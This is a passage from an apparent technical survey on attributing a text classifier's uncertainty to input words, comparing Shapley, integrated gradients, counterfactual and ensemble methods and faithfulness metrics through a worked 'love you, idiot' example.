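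The result also depends on whether the output is above or below 0.5. If the probability of "offensive" were 0.45, the predicted label would be "inoffensive" and "idiot" would become the only uncertain word, although the classifier would be just as uncertain as before. When a model is uncertain about a contested text, its output is often near 0.5, so a small change to the model could reverse the explanation.

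*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with treating negative scores as signs of uncertainty. A model that predicts house prices may rely heavily on size. If a house is much larger than any in the training data, its size can be the main reason for both the high predicted price and the model's uncertainty.

### Entropy as the payoff

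Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the number that it divides between the words. The most direct choice is the entropy of the classifier's output. For our message and its parts, the entropies are:

| Text | Probability of "offensive" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "love you, idiot" | 0.55 | 0.993 |
| "idiot" | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| "love you" | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.469 |

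As before, we add the two parts in both orders and average the changes:

| Order | Change from "idiot" | Change from "love you" |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" first | 0 | +0.524 |
| "love you" first | +0.706 | −0.183 |
| Average | +0.353 | +0.171 |

Both scores are positive, so both parts of the message contribute to the uncertainty, with "idiot" contributing about twice as much as the other part. The scores add up to 0.524 bits, the difference between the entropies of the full message and the empty text. The scores would be the same if the probability of "offensive" were 0.45 instead of 0.55, so they avoid the reversal that affects uncertain words.

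The averages still hide the most important part, which is the interaction between the two phrases. Added alone to the empty text, "idiot" leaves the entropy unchanged and "love you" lowers it by 0.183 bits. If these effects added up, the message would have an entropy of 0.286 bits. Its actual entropy is 0.993, so the interaction contributes +0.706 bits, which is more than the whole rise of 0.524. The classifier's uncertainty is low for either phrase alone and comes from their combination. A Shapley-Taylor index, which scores pairs as well as single words, would show this directly. These pair scores are probably worth the extra computation for texts that combine affection with insults or praise with criticism.

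### What the scores add up to

Entropy is only one of the payoffs that Watson and colleagues analyse. Let x be the full text, x_S the words in a subset S, and Y the label. The main value functions are:

- v_KL(S) = −D_KL(p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S)). This is the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the output for the subset approximates the output for the full text.
- v_IG(S) = −H(Y | x_S). This is the information gain version, which gives positive scores to words that reduce uncertainty.
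- v_H(S) = H(Y | x_S). This is the entropy version, with the same scores in the opposite direction.
- v_H*(S) = E[H(Y | X) | x_S]. This fills in the missing words in many ways and averages the entropies of the completed texts.

For our message, with missing words deleted and the empty text as the reference, the scores are:

| Payoff | "idiot" | "love you" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | +0.867 | +0.035 | 0.903, the divergence between the outputs for the full and empty texts |
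| Information gain | −0.353 | −0.171 | −0.524, the uncertainty that the message removes |
| Entropy | +0.353 | +0.171 | 0.524, the uncertainty that the message adds |

Unlike the other two, the Kullback-Leibler scores measure how much each word helps to reproduce the classifier's final output, whether that output is certain or uncertain. "Love you" contributes almost nothing on average, because it helps a lot next to "idiot" but misleads about as much when it appears alone.

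If we simply delete words, each subset has one output, so v_H and v_H* are the same. They differ when we fill the gaps with other words. In the last section's example, nine of ten completions of "love you, …" had a 0.05 probability of being offensive and the tenth had 0.65. v_H is the entropy of the average output, 0.11, which is 0.500 bits. v_H* is the average of the ten entropies, which is 0.351 bits. v_H includes our uncertainty about the missing word, while v_H* measures only how uncertain the classifier is when given a complete message.

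The second number, v_H*, therefore seems better suited to explaining a classifier's uncertainty, and Watson and colleagues used it in all their experiments. It is also easier to compute, because it needs only the model's outputs for complete inputs, whereas v_H requires the true label probabilities for every partial input (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*). With v_H*, the scores add up to the difference between the text's entropy and the average entropy of all texts. A positive score means that a word makes the classifier more uncertain than it is on a typical text.

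Watson and colleagues applied the method to a language model that labels film reviews, but they show explanations for only two reviews. In one, the model's uncertainty seemed to come from "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". In the other, it came partly from the words "laughing and crying". Both explanations are plausible, and both involve the kind of clash that makes "love you, idiot" uncertain. But two examples are too few to show how often the method finds such clashes, and they did not compare the highlighted words with human disagreement.

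As with ordinary Shapley values, the scores for long texts are estimated from a sample of subsets. The formula gives more weight to very small and very large subsets, so for a text of 40 words, just over 0.1% of the subsets account for half of the total weight. But covering 90% of the weight takes more than half of the subsets.

### Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty

Watson and colleagues can also explain an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The payoff for the aleatoric part, which is usually compared with annotator disagreement, is the members' average entropy, and the payoff for the epistemic part is the rest of the total uncertainty. Shapley values preserve sums, so a word's aleatoric and epistemic scores add up to its score for the total.

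Suppose that our classifier is an ensemble of two. Both members give 0.90 to "idiot", 0.05 to "love you" and 0.10 to the empty text. For the full message, one gives 0.90 and the other 0.20, which average to 0.55 as before. The scores in bits are:

| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | +0.353 | +0.155 | +0.199 |
| "love you" | +0.171 | −0.028 | +0.199 |
| Sum | +0.524 | +0.126 | +0.397 |

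About three quarters of the added uncertainty is epistemic. The members' predictions agree for each part of the message, but the members have learned to combine the parts differently. "Love you" adds to the total uncertainty only because of this difference, and its aleatoric score is slightly negative. If both members had given the full message 0.55, the epistemic scores would be zero and the aleatoric scores would equal the totals. Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

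Identical total scores for the same message can therefore have two different explanations. Someone who wants to know why annotators disagree should look at the aleatoric scores, while someone deciding which texts to add to the training data should look at the epistemic ones. The split is only as reliable as the ensemble. Watson and colleagues also note that other researchers have challenged the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty can simply be added together.

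### Uncertainty about several answers at once

When a model predicts several things together, their total entropy also depends on how they are related. If a model predicts how two particular people will vote on a message, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of choosing "offensive", each vote has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has 2 bits if the votes are independent, but only 1 bit if the two people always vote in opposite ways, because one vote then reveals the other.

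A political slogan might turn the first situation into the second. It would guarantee that the two people disagree without making either vote more uncertain. If we explained the uncertainty about each vote separately, the slogan would score zero.

Koenen and colleagues use three payoffs. The first is the entropy of each answer separately, the second is the entropy that remains in each answer once the earlier answers are known, and the third is the entropy of all the answers together. A word's scores for the second payoff add up to its score for the third. The sum of its scores for the first payoff, minus its score for the third, measures how much the word changes the dependence between the answers.

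One simulation included an input that affected only this dependence. The input scored zero for every separate answer but had the largest negative effect on the sequential scores. The method has also been applied to bicycle rentals and electricity demand, but not to text. It would help explain a model of annotators only if the model represented how people's votes depend on each other. If the model had a separate, independent output for each annotator, the dependence would always be zero.

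### Comparing a text with one the model is sure about

All the scores so far depend on the reference, which is the empty text. The entropy for the empty text is already 0.469 bits, so the Shapley values for our message sum to only 0.524 of its 0.993 bits. If the classifier gave the empty text a probability of 0.5, adding the message would lower the entropy by 0.007 bits, and the Shapley values would sum to almost zero.

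Counterfactual methods avoid this by comparing an uncertain input with a similar one that the model is sure about. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest realistic change that makes the model certain. Their method, CLUE, minimises

uncertainty of the new input + distance from the original input

If any change to the input were allowed, it would be easy to lower the model's uncertainty, but the result would often be nonsense. On handwritten digits, following the gradient of the uncertainty leads to a noisy image that the model classifies with low uncertainty. CLUE therefore searches among the outputs of a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic inputs. For an ambiguous digit, it finds a plausible digit with the confusing part redrawn, and the difference between the two images is the explanation.

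In a user study, machine learning students saw one case that the model was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, 62% when another person had chosen it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when it was produced by following the gradient. These are good results for CLUE, but only ten students took each version, and the data were tables about law students and criminal defendants.

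Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on tables and images, not text. Applying it to text would be harder because the search moves in small steps and words can't change gradually. The idea still fits contested messages well. Suppose our classifier gives "love you, mum" a 0.01 probability of being offensive and "hate you, idiot" 0.99. Each changes one word of "love you, idiot" and removes nearly all the uncertainty, but in opposite directions. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that an input can have several counterfactuals and suggest finding them by starting the search from different points. For a message that divides people, showing both counterfactuals would be more informative than showing one.

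### Path methods

A counterfactual shows what to change, but it doesn't measure how much each word contributes. Integrated gradients could provide such scores if we replaced the label's probability with the entropy. If we apply the last section's formula for half-faded words to our message, with the empty text as the reference, "idiot" gets about +0.61 bits and "love you" gets −0.09. The Shapley value for "love you" was +0.171, so the phrase lowers the uncertainty according to integrated gradients but raises it according to the Shapley value, even though the two methods gave identical scores when we explained the probability.

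The difference arises because the integral covers the whole path. As both parts of the message fade in, the probability of "offensive" rises from 0.10 to 0.55 and stays below 0.5 for about three quarters of the way. On that stretch, "love you" pulls the probability away from 0.5 and makes the classifier more certain. Over the rest of the path, it pulls the probability back towards 0.5 and adds uncertainty. The early part outweighs the part closest to the actual message, so the integral counts "love you" as reducing uncertainty overall.

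Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, found that simple adaptations of integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP performed poorly at explaining uncertainty in images. Their alternative combines path integrals with counterfactuals:

1. Find a realistic image that resembles the original, has the same predicted label and leaves the classifier almost completely certain.
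2. Use a generative model to create a path of realistic images from this reference to the original.
3. Add up the changes in entropy along the path and assign them to the pixels.

The reference has nearly zero entropy, so the scores add up to almost all of the original's uncertainty. This leaves no unexplained remainder like our 0.469 bits.

Requiring the reference to keep the same predicted label causes a problem for contested texts. Since the classifier calls our message offensive, the reference would have to be something like "hate you, idiot". On a straight path from there, only one word changes, so the whole rise of 0.912 bits is attributed to "love". "Idiot" gets nothing because it is in both messages. If the probability of "offensive" were 0.45 instead of 0.55, the reference would be "love you, mum" and the whole rise would be attributed to "idiot". The same reversal affects uncertain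 words. Using one reference for each label would solve the problem, but each text would then have two explanations. Perez and colleagues tested the method on digits, clothing and faces, but not on text.

### Explaining disagreement between ensemble members

With an ensemble, we can also measure uncertainty as the variance of the members' outputs. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain this variance by first running an ordinary attribution method on each member. They then calculate how the scores vary together:

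R_ij = covariance of the scores for words i and j across the members

If i and j are the same word, R_ij is the variance of its score, which is high when members give the word very different scores. For two different words, a positive value means members that score one word highly also tend to score the other highly, which adds to the uncertainty. A negative value means the differences between members on the two words partly cancel out. If each member's scores add up to its output, all the entries add up to the variance of the outputs.

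For the ensemble of two above, the members' Shapley values are:

| | First member | Second member | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | +0.825 | +0.475 | 0.031 |
| "love you" | −0.025 | −0.375 | 0.031 |
| Output for the message | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.1225 |

The covariance between the two parts is also 0.031, and it counts twice because the pair appears in both orders. Half of the variance in the output therefore comes from the pair. In the entropy-based scores, too, the uncertainty came mainly from the combination of the two parts.

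Bley and colleagues tested the method on seven prediction tasks with numerical data. They removed features in order of their scores and measured how quickly the uncertainty fell, using the area under the resulting curve (lower is better). The best version, which kept only each feature's own variance and ignored all pairs, had an average area of 0.269. Sharing the pair values between the features gave 0.284, applying the same underlying attribution method directly to the variance gave 0.288, and integrated gradients gave 0.333. Bley and colleagues suggest that pair effects are hard to assign to single features and less reliable once other features have changed.

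The researchers also trained an ensemble on photographs of faces without glasses, then showed it people wearing them. The explanations highlighted the glasses, but did so much less after the ensemble was also trained on photographs of people with glasses. This demonstration is convincing for epistemic uncertainty because the researchers knew what the ensemble had not seen.

The method is less suitable for explaining why people disagree. If both members of our ensemble gave the message a probability of 0.55, the variance would be zero and the method would have nothing to attribute, although the entropy would still be 0.993 bits. An ideal model should show this combination of zero variance and high entropy on a text that divides its readers evenly.

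The covariance approach also needs an attribution method that gives the same scores each time. LIME and the usual estimates of Shapley values rely on random samples, so their scores vary even for a single model, and the covariance includes this noise as if it were uncertainty. When Schiller and colleagues repeated the calculation on wine-quality data, the feature rankings from integrated gradients barely changed between runs, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The correlation was only about 0.12 for LIME and about 0.01 for sampled Shapley values. Like Bley and colleagues, they did not test the method on text.

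### Recent methods for large language models

Attribution is harder for large language models because they write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and users often can't see their internal calculations. When those calculations are available, *U-Space* (Rohrbach, Eisenbarth and Cavallaro, 2026) uses them to measure uncertainty token by token. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal states that correspond to uncertainty and projects each token's state onto them. The resulting map shows where in a text the model's uncertainty appears, which is not necessarily where it comes from. For example, a model that reads from left to right can't detect the clash in "love you, idiot" until it reaches "idiot", even though "love you" is also part of the cause.

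Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, return to entropy-based Shapley values, but they clarify ambiguous phrases instead of deleting them. Their system, ShaQ, uses language models for each step:

1. Find the ambiguous phrases in the input.
2. Write several possible clarifications of each phrase.
3. Answer the input repeatedly under every combination of clarifications.
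4. Group answers with the same meaning and calculate their entropy.

The payoff for clarifying a set of phrases A is the average reduction in entropy:

v(A) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, c_A)]

Here c_A stands for the clarifications of the phrases in A. Each phrase's Shapley value is its share of the reduction in uncertainty from clarifying every phrase. Lee and colleagues calculate the partly clarified cases by averaging the fully clarified ones, which guarantees that no Shapley value is negative. Their method also avoids the ungrammatical fragments that deleting phrases produces.

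For example, "love you" could be sincere or sarcastic. Suppose these readings are equally likely and give probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90 that the message is offensive, however we interpret "idiot". The average is again 0.55. Clarifying "love you" would reduce the entropy from 0.993 to 0.595 bits on average, so its score is 0.397, while "idiot" scores zero. This is the same calculation as for the epistemic part of the two-member ensemble, with two readings of one message in place of two models. Lee and colleagues interpret the result as aleatoric because the variation comes from the input.

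The tests of ShaQ used open questions and pairs of sentences, and the task was to tell ambiguous inputs from clear ones. On the sentence pairs, with GPT-5.4 mini, ShaQ scored an ambiguous input higher than a clear one 78% of the time, compared with 55% for an earlier clarification method and 49% for leave-one-out. On the questions, ShaQ did better than the earlier method with GPT-4 (66% against 61%) but slightly worse with GPT-5.4 mini (64% against 65%).

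These tests mostly measure whether the total uncertainty is right. The phrases' scores add up to the same total however ShaQ divides it among them, so a good total doesn't show that the right phrase got the highest score. Lee and colleagues also tried using only the highest score for each input, which worked about as well. There is less evidence that ShaQ locates the ambiguity correctly, and it consists largely of examples. In a simulated medical interview, a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", ShaQ flagged the description, and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm contained blood.

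In another test, a language model used each method's scores to rewrite uncertain questions. ShaQ's scores led to the largest fall in entropy with the fewest edits, but the margin over the next best method was small (entropy fell by 0.039 against 0.033, with 5.5 words edited against 6.5).

Clarifying a phrase addresses two causes of annotator disagreement, ambiguous wording and missing context, more directly than deleting it does. It does not explain differences of view, which Sandri and colleagues found to be the main cause of disagreement about offensive tweets. Two people can agree that "love you" is sincere and still disagree about whether "idiot" is acceptable between friends. In the example, this kind of disagreement would be part of the 0.595 bits of uncertainty that remain after clarification, which ShaQ does not assign to any phrase.

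## How can a reader tell whether an attribution is right?

In the last section, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave "love you" opposite signs when used to explain the same classifier's uncertainty about "love you, idiot". A reader can't check either attribution against a correct answer, because nobody knows independently how much each word contributed.

Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. An explanation can be right in two senses. It is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it matches the reasons people would give. LIME's explanation of the atheism classifier, with words such as "Posting" and "Host", was faithful but not plausible. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is more dangerous, because it can hide a badly trained model.

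*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text tasks in which people marked the evidence for each label, shows that one attribution method can match human evidence better than another but be worse at finding the words that affect the model's confidence. On film reviews, attention weights matched the marked words better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where random scores got 0.259 and a perfect match is 1). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words.

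### Deleting the marked words or keeping only those

The second comparison uses one of two faithfulness measures in *ERASER*. If m is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text, they are:

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(marked words alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the model needed the marked words. Low sufficiency is good because it means that those words were enough. For "love you, idiot", the results are:

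| Marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35 |
| "love you" | 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35 | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 |
| The whole message | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 | 0 |

Marking "idiot" alone gets the best result on both measures.

Attribution methods give each word a score, so comparing these scores with the words people marked requires choosing how many of the top-scoring words to count. *ERASER* either uses the average number of words that people marked in each dataset or averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Both options ignore the sizes of the scores, so two explanations that select the same words get the same result even if one gives nearly all the credit to a single word.

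*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests that use every word's score. These tests set a random part of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero instead of deleting the word. If a word has a score of 0.8, the soft comprehensiveness test zeroes about 80% of its numbers, and the soft sufficiency test keeps about 80%.

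They then checked how often each measure rated a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Across four tasks and five attribution methods, the soft version raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. This is a clear improvement, but the shares are still low, since random guessing would be right half the time. Ties may partly explain this, because they count as failures here. They could be common, since Zhao and Aletras treat negative changes as zero.

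The choice of measure also affected which attribution method looked best. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input, scored highest on soft comprehensiveness but second lowest on ordinary comprehensiveness. A single faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### A test for explanations of uncertainty

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are tests for explanations of a label. "Idiot" explains well why the classifier chose "offensive", but it leaves out half of what makes the classifier uncertain. When the input is only "idiot", the classifier's confidence rises to 0.90. The explanation therefore passes the sufficiency test, even though most of the uncertainty we wanted to explain has disappeared.

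An equivalent test for uncertainty would replace the label's probability with the entropy of the output:

| Marked words | Fall in entropy when they are deleted | Fall in entropy when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.706 bits | 0.524 bits |
| "love you" | 0.524 bits | 0.706 bits |
| The whole message | 0.524 bits | 0 |

A good explanation should have a high value in the first column. Its value in the second should be near zero, because the model should be as unsure about the marked words alone as about the full text. Only the whole message passes both tests. On the deletion test alone, "idiot" would score higher than the whole message, because deleting "idiot" leaves "love you", and the classifier is more certain about "love you" than about an empty text.

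The deletion tests in the last section, by Chen, Du and Ji and by Bley and colleagues, cover only the first column.

The entropy test needs two safeguards. Marking every word always gives a zero in the second column, so the test should compare only explanations of equal length. It should also measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for the fragment and the full text, because the two outputs can have the same entropy but favor opposite labels.

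### The objection that deletion creates unnatural texts

All of these tests run the model on incomplete text. If the probability falls, the deleted words may have been important, or the model may respond badly to broken sentences. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) credit the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and others.

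They reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model. Changing the words changed the output. A model that had seen fragments in training might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

They think a related objection is more serious. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs can depend on the random numbers that training started from. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and explain its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. Every score depends on the output for the mask token, which never appeared in that training. Two equally accurate models could therefore give the same word quite different scores.

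There are several remedies, and most of them change the model:

- Retraining: delete the top-ranked words from the training texts, train a new model and see how far its accuracy falls. This makes the shortened texts familiar, but it is expensive and tests the new model instead of the original.
- Training on fragments: Hase and colleagues added a shortened copy of each training text, with 5% to 50% of its words and the same label. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words.
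- Training with masks: *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model on masked texts and adds a statistical check that the masked inputs resemble the training data. Such models usually see only 12% or 15% of words masked in their original training, while faithfulness tests can mask all of them.

Training on fragments seems the best option for anyone already building a classifier, but it has a side effect on contested texts. If "love you, idiot" has the label "offensive", its fragment "love you" gets that label too. With enough data, the model's output for "love you" should approach the share of offensive messages among all those that could be shortened to it. A missing word then means "unknown" instead of "absent", which makes the attribution scores more reliable but also changes them.

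Unfamiliar fragments also make the tests easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a model in a program that detects shortened texts and answers them differently. On a task about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while F1 on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2. A high score is meaningful only if nobody has optimised the model for the test.

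### How often do attribution methods disagree?

If no test can certify one explanation, a reader can run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Nearly all said that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

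Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The table applies them to the two explanations of uncertainty from the start of this section, counting both parts of the message as top words. The Shapley values were +0.353 for "idiot" and +0.171 for "love you", and the integrated gradients scores were +0.61 and −0.09.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
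| Feature agreement | Share of the top words that both methods select | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share selected by both and in the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share selected by both and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs in the same order | 1 |

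The methods give opposite results on whether "love you" adds to the uncertainty or reduces it, yet four measures show perfect agreement between them. Any claim that two methods agree or disagree should therefore name the measure used.

For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to sort news into world, sports, business and science, and compared the top 11 words from six attribution methods. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is harsh because a word ranked one place lower by the second method counts as a complete miss. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would score about 0.02. Rank correlation over all the words was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others.

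The disagreement was stronger for text than for tables of data, possibly because texts have more features. It tended to be as strong or stronger for more complex models. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either gave an arbitrary rule for resolving conflicts, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know how.

### The number of top words and the choice between neighbours

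Part of the conflict comes from how researchers compare the methods. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compares six attribution methods on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its agreement score for each text is the share of methods that selected a word, averaged over every word that at least one method selected. With two methods, the score is 0.5 if they have no words in common and 1 if they select the same words.

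Agreement generally rose with the number of top words, since any two long selections from a short text must overlap. Kamp and colleagues therefore let the number vary. They counted a word as important if its score was higher than its neighbours' and above the text's average. This rule selected an average of 7.3 words for integrated gradients and 4.5 for a version of SHAP. It improved agreement for integrated gradients and for gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding), but only slightly compared with always choosing four words.

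A second paper by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, looked at which words each method selects. Punctuation filled about 10% of the top four places for three gradient-based methods, although a full stop is a poor clue to the label because almost every sentence in the data ends with one. Methods also selected different words from the same phrase. In 1,951 two-word phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient selected the noun, but gradient × input selected "the" in 899 of them.

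If two attribution methods pick different words in the same phrase, a word-by-word comparison counts this as disagreement. When Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69. They report that agreement was 0.12 above chance for phrases, compared with 0.07 for words.

The chance levels in that comparison assume four selected words per text, but the agreement figures come from the variable selection, which usually picks more. The same paper has a fairer baseline, which shuffles each method's scores and applies the same selection rule. This baseline averages about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases, and the measured agreement is only about 0.03 higher in both cases. Integrated gradients and gradient × input mostly agreed with other methods no more than with their own shuffled scores. The methods appear to agree more when phrases are compared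 instead of words, but much of that gain seems to be chance overlap.

Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement between attribution methods could be used cautiously as a proxy for faithfulness, since a result that several independent methods confirm is more likely to be correct. They also warn that similar methods may agree by design. LIME and SHAP, which agreed most in their tests, both work by removing words.

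### What the impossibility theorem says

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that agreement between methods can be worthless for some questions. Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature varies within a small range, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The user looks only at the attribution scores and chooses one. The theorem has four conditions:

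- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output for the reference inputs.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function and its own reference values.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference inputs have values outside the small range.
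- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between the answers satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that behave in the first way, that the rule correctly chooses the first answer. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that behave in the second way, that it correctly chooses the second. Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so using the scores is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

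The proof uses the fact that these scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the text. We can adjust that distant behaviour to give a feature any score without changing what the model does near the text. Two models can therefore give a feature the same score even though, as the feature increases, the output rises in one model and falls in the other.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on tables and images, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but not on images. They did not test text. The theorem also doesn't cover deleting whole words, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values. It applies more naturally to the continuous numbers in a word's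 embedding.

In the models constructed for the theorem's proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score, and that score is still useless for choosing between the two answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey's survey cites it as proof of this.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question and querying the model directly. To find out whether the classifier would still call the message offensive without "idiot", we can delete the word and run the classifier again.

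### When is a conflict informative?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share the same choices. These include the reference input, the rule for removing words and any path between the reference and the text. Otherwise, the methods answer different questions and we shouldn't expect the same answer. They recommend four steps before reporting a conflict:

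1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or tokens.
2. Compare their references and removal rules.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the conflict survives these checks.

This seems right, and it casts doubt on many published comparisons, including those between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP. A conflict that remains when methods share the same output, reference and removal rule can be useful. Leave-one-out and Shapley values still gave "idiot" different scores under those conditions because they treat its interaction with "love you" differently. Without that interaction, the two methods would agree exactly. Their conflict therefore shows that the classifier's response to one part of the text depends on the other.

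### Explanations that change from run to run

The third step matters most for LIME and Kernel SHAP because they sample randomly. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) explained the same predictions repeatedly and measured how much the ranking of features changed, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. On medical data with eight features, LIME scored 0.160 and Kernel SHAP 0.058. On artificial data with 100 features, LIME scored 0.569 and Kernel SHAP 0.991.

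The last figure probably reflects a numerical failure rather than ordinary sampling noise, because the reported confidence intervals for Kernel SHAP's scores were about 10⁴⁴ wide. LIME's result is more credible and suggests that LIME's rankings can become unreliable when there are many features. A feature's importance had almost no correlation with the stability of its score, so even the top features' scores could be unstable.

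Madaan and colleagues traced much of the instability to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from one label to the other. If two parts of the boundary are about equally close to an input, different samples can capture different parts and produce different explanations. Explanations were usually stable if the second-closest part was at least 5% farther away than the closest. This rule identified stable cases with 89.2% precision and 95.1% recall. More complex models also had less stable explanations.

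These experiments used only tabular data, but the lesson also applies to text. If two runs of LIME rank the words of a message differently, a conflict between LIME and another method may be only sampling noise. The user should increase the number of samples until LIME's ranking stops changing.

### Does disagreement between methods show that a text is subjective?

Some researchers have taken conflicting attributions as a sign that a text is subjective. The idea is attractive, because it would let us find divisive texts without asking any annotators. It requires four premises:

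1. **The conflict comes from the model's response to the text.** This is plausible only after the checks that Sarpong and Commey recommend. Otherwise, the cause may be different references, sampling noise or one method's habit of selecting "the" instead of the noun.

2. **Methods conflict more when the model is unsure.** The evidence for this is thin. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) proposes agreement as a sign of model uncertainty, because five methods all selected clear terms such as "metastatic" and "liver" but diverged where the model had no such term. Madaan and colleagues also found that explanations were usually less stable for points on the decision boundary than for the original inputs. Neither result establishes that conflict between methods tracks uncertainty across ordinary texts.

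3. **The model is unsure where people disagree.** This has support, but the link is weak. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested 13 models on whether one sentence follows from another, and the median correlation between the entropy of a model's output and the entropy of human labels was 0.235. When the first sentence was replaced by a picture, it was 0.147. Singh and Pakrashi, who found somewhat higher correlations for images, advise checking this link on data with several annotators per item before relying on it.

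4. **People disagree because the text is subjective.** This is often true of offensive language, but missing context, ambiguous wording and vague instructions also divide people.

Disagreement between attribution methods does not always follow the model's uncertainty. For the earlier message with two redundant insults, leave-one-out gave each insult a score of 0 and Shapley values gave each +0.425, although the classifier is confident and most readers would probably agree with it. Now suppose that a single word raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50 and no other word has any effect. Both methods give that word +0.40, even though the classifier is as unsure as possible about the text.

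The news classifier results are a problem for the whole inference, because the attribution methods disagreed strongly about texts whose topic is rarely a matter of opinion. If methods disagree about most texts, disagreement alone can't identify the subjective ones. An unusually large disagreement might still be informative, but only in comparison with other texts of similar length.

Even if all four premises held to some degree, the signal would probably be faint. A correlation of 0.5 between the conflict among methods and the model's entropy would be a strong result. But if the conflict were related to human disagreement only through that entropy, its correlation with human disagreement would be about 0.5 × 0.235, or 0.12, which is little more than 1% of the variation. The model's entropy would be a better signal and take much less computation.

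There is better evidence that a text divides annotators when different models disagree about its label than when explanations of one model disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the labels from 13 language models varied much more on texts where two human annotators disagreed than on texts where the annotators agreed. Attribution methods, however, can conflict even when every model gives the same label.

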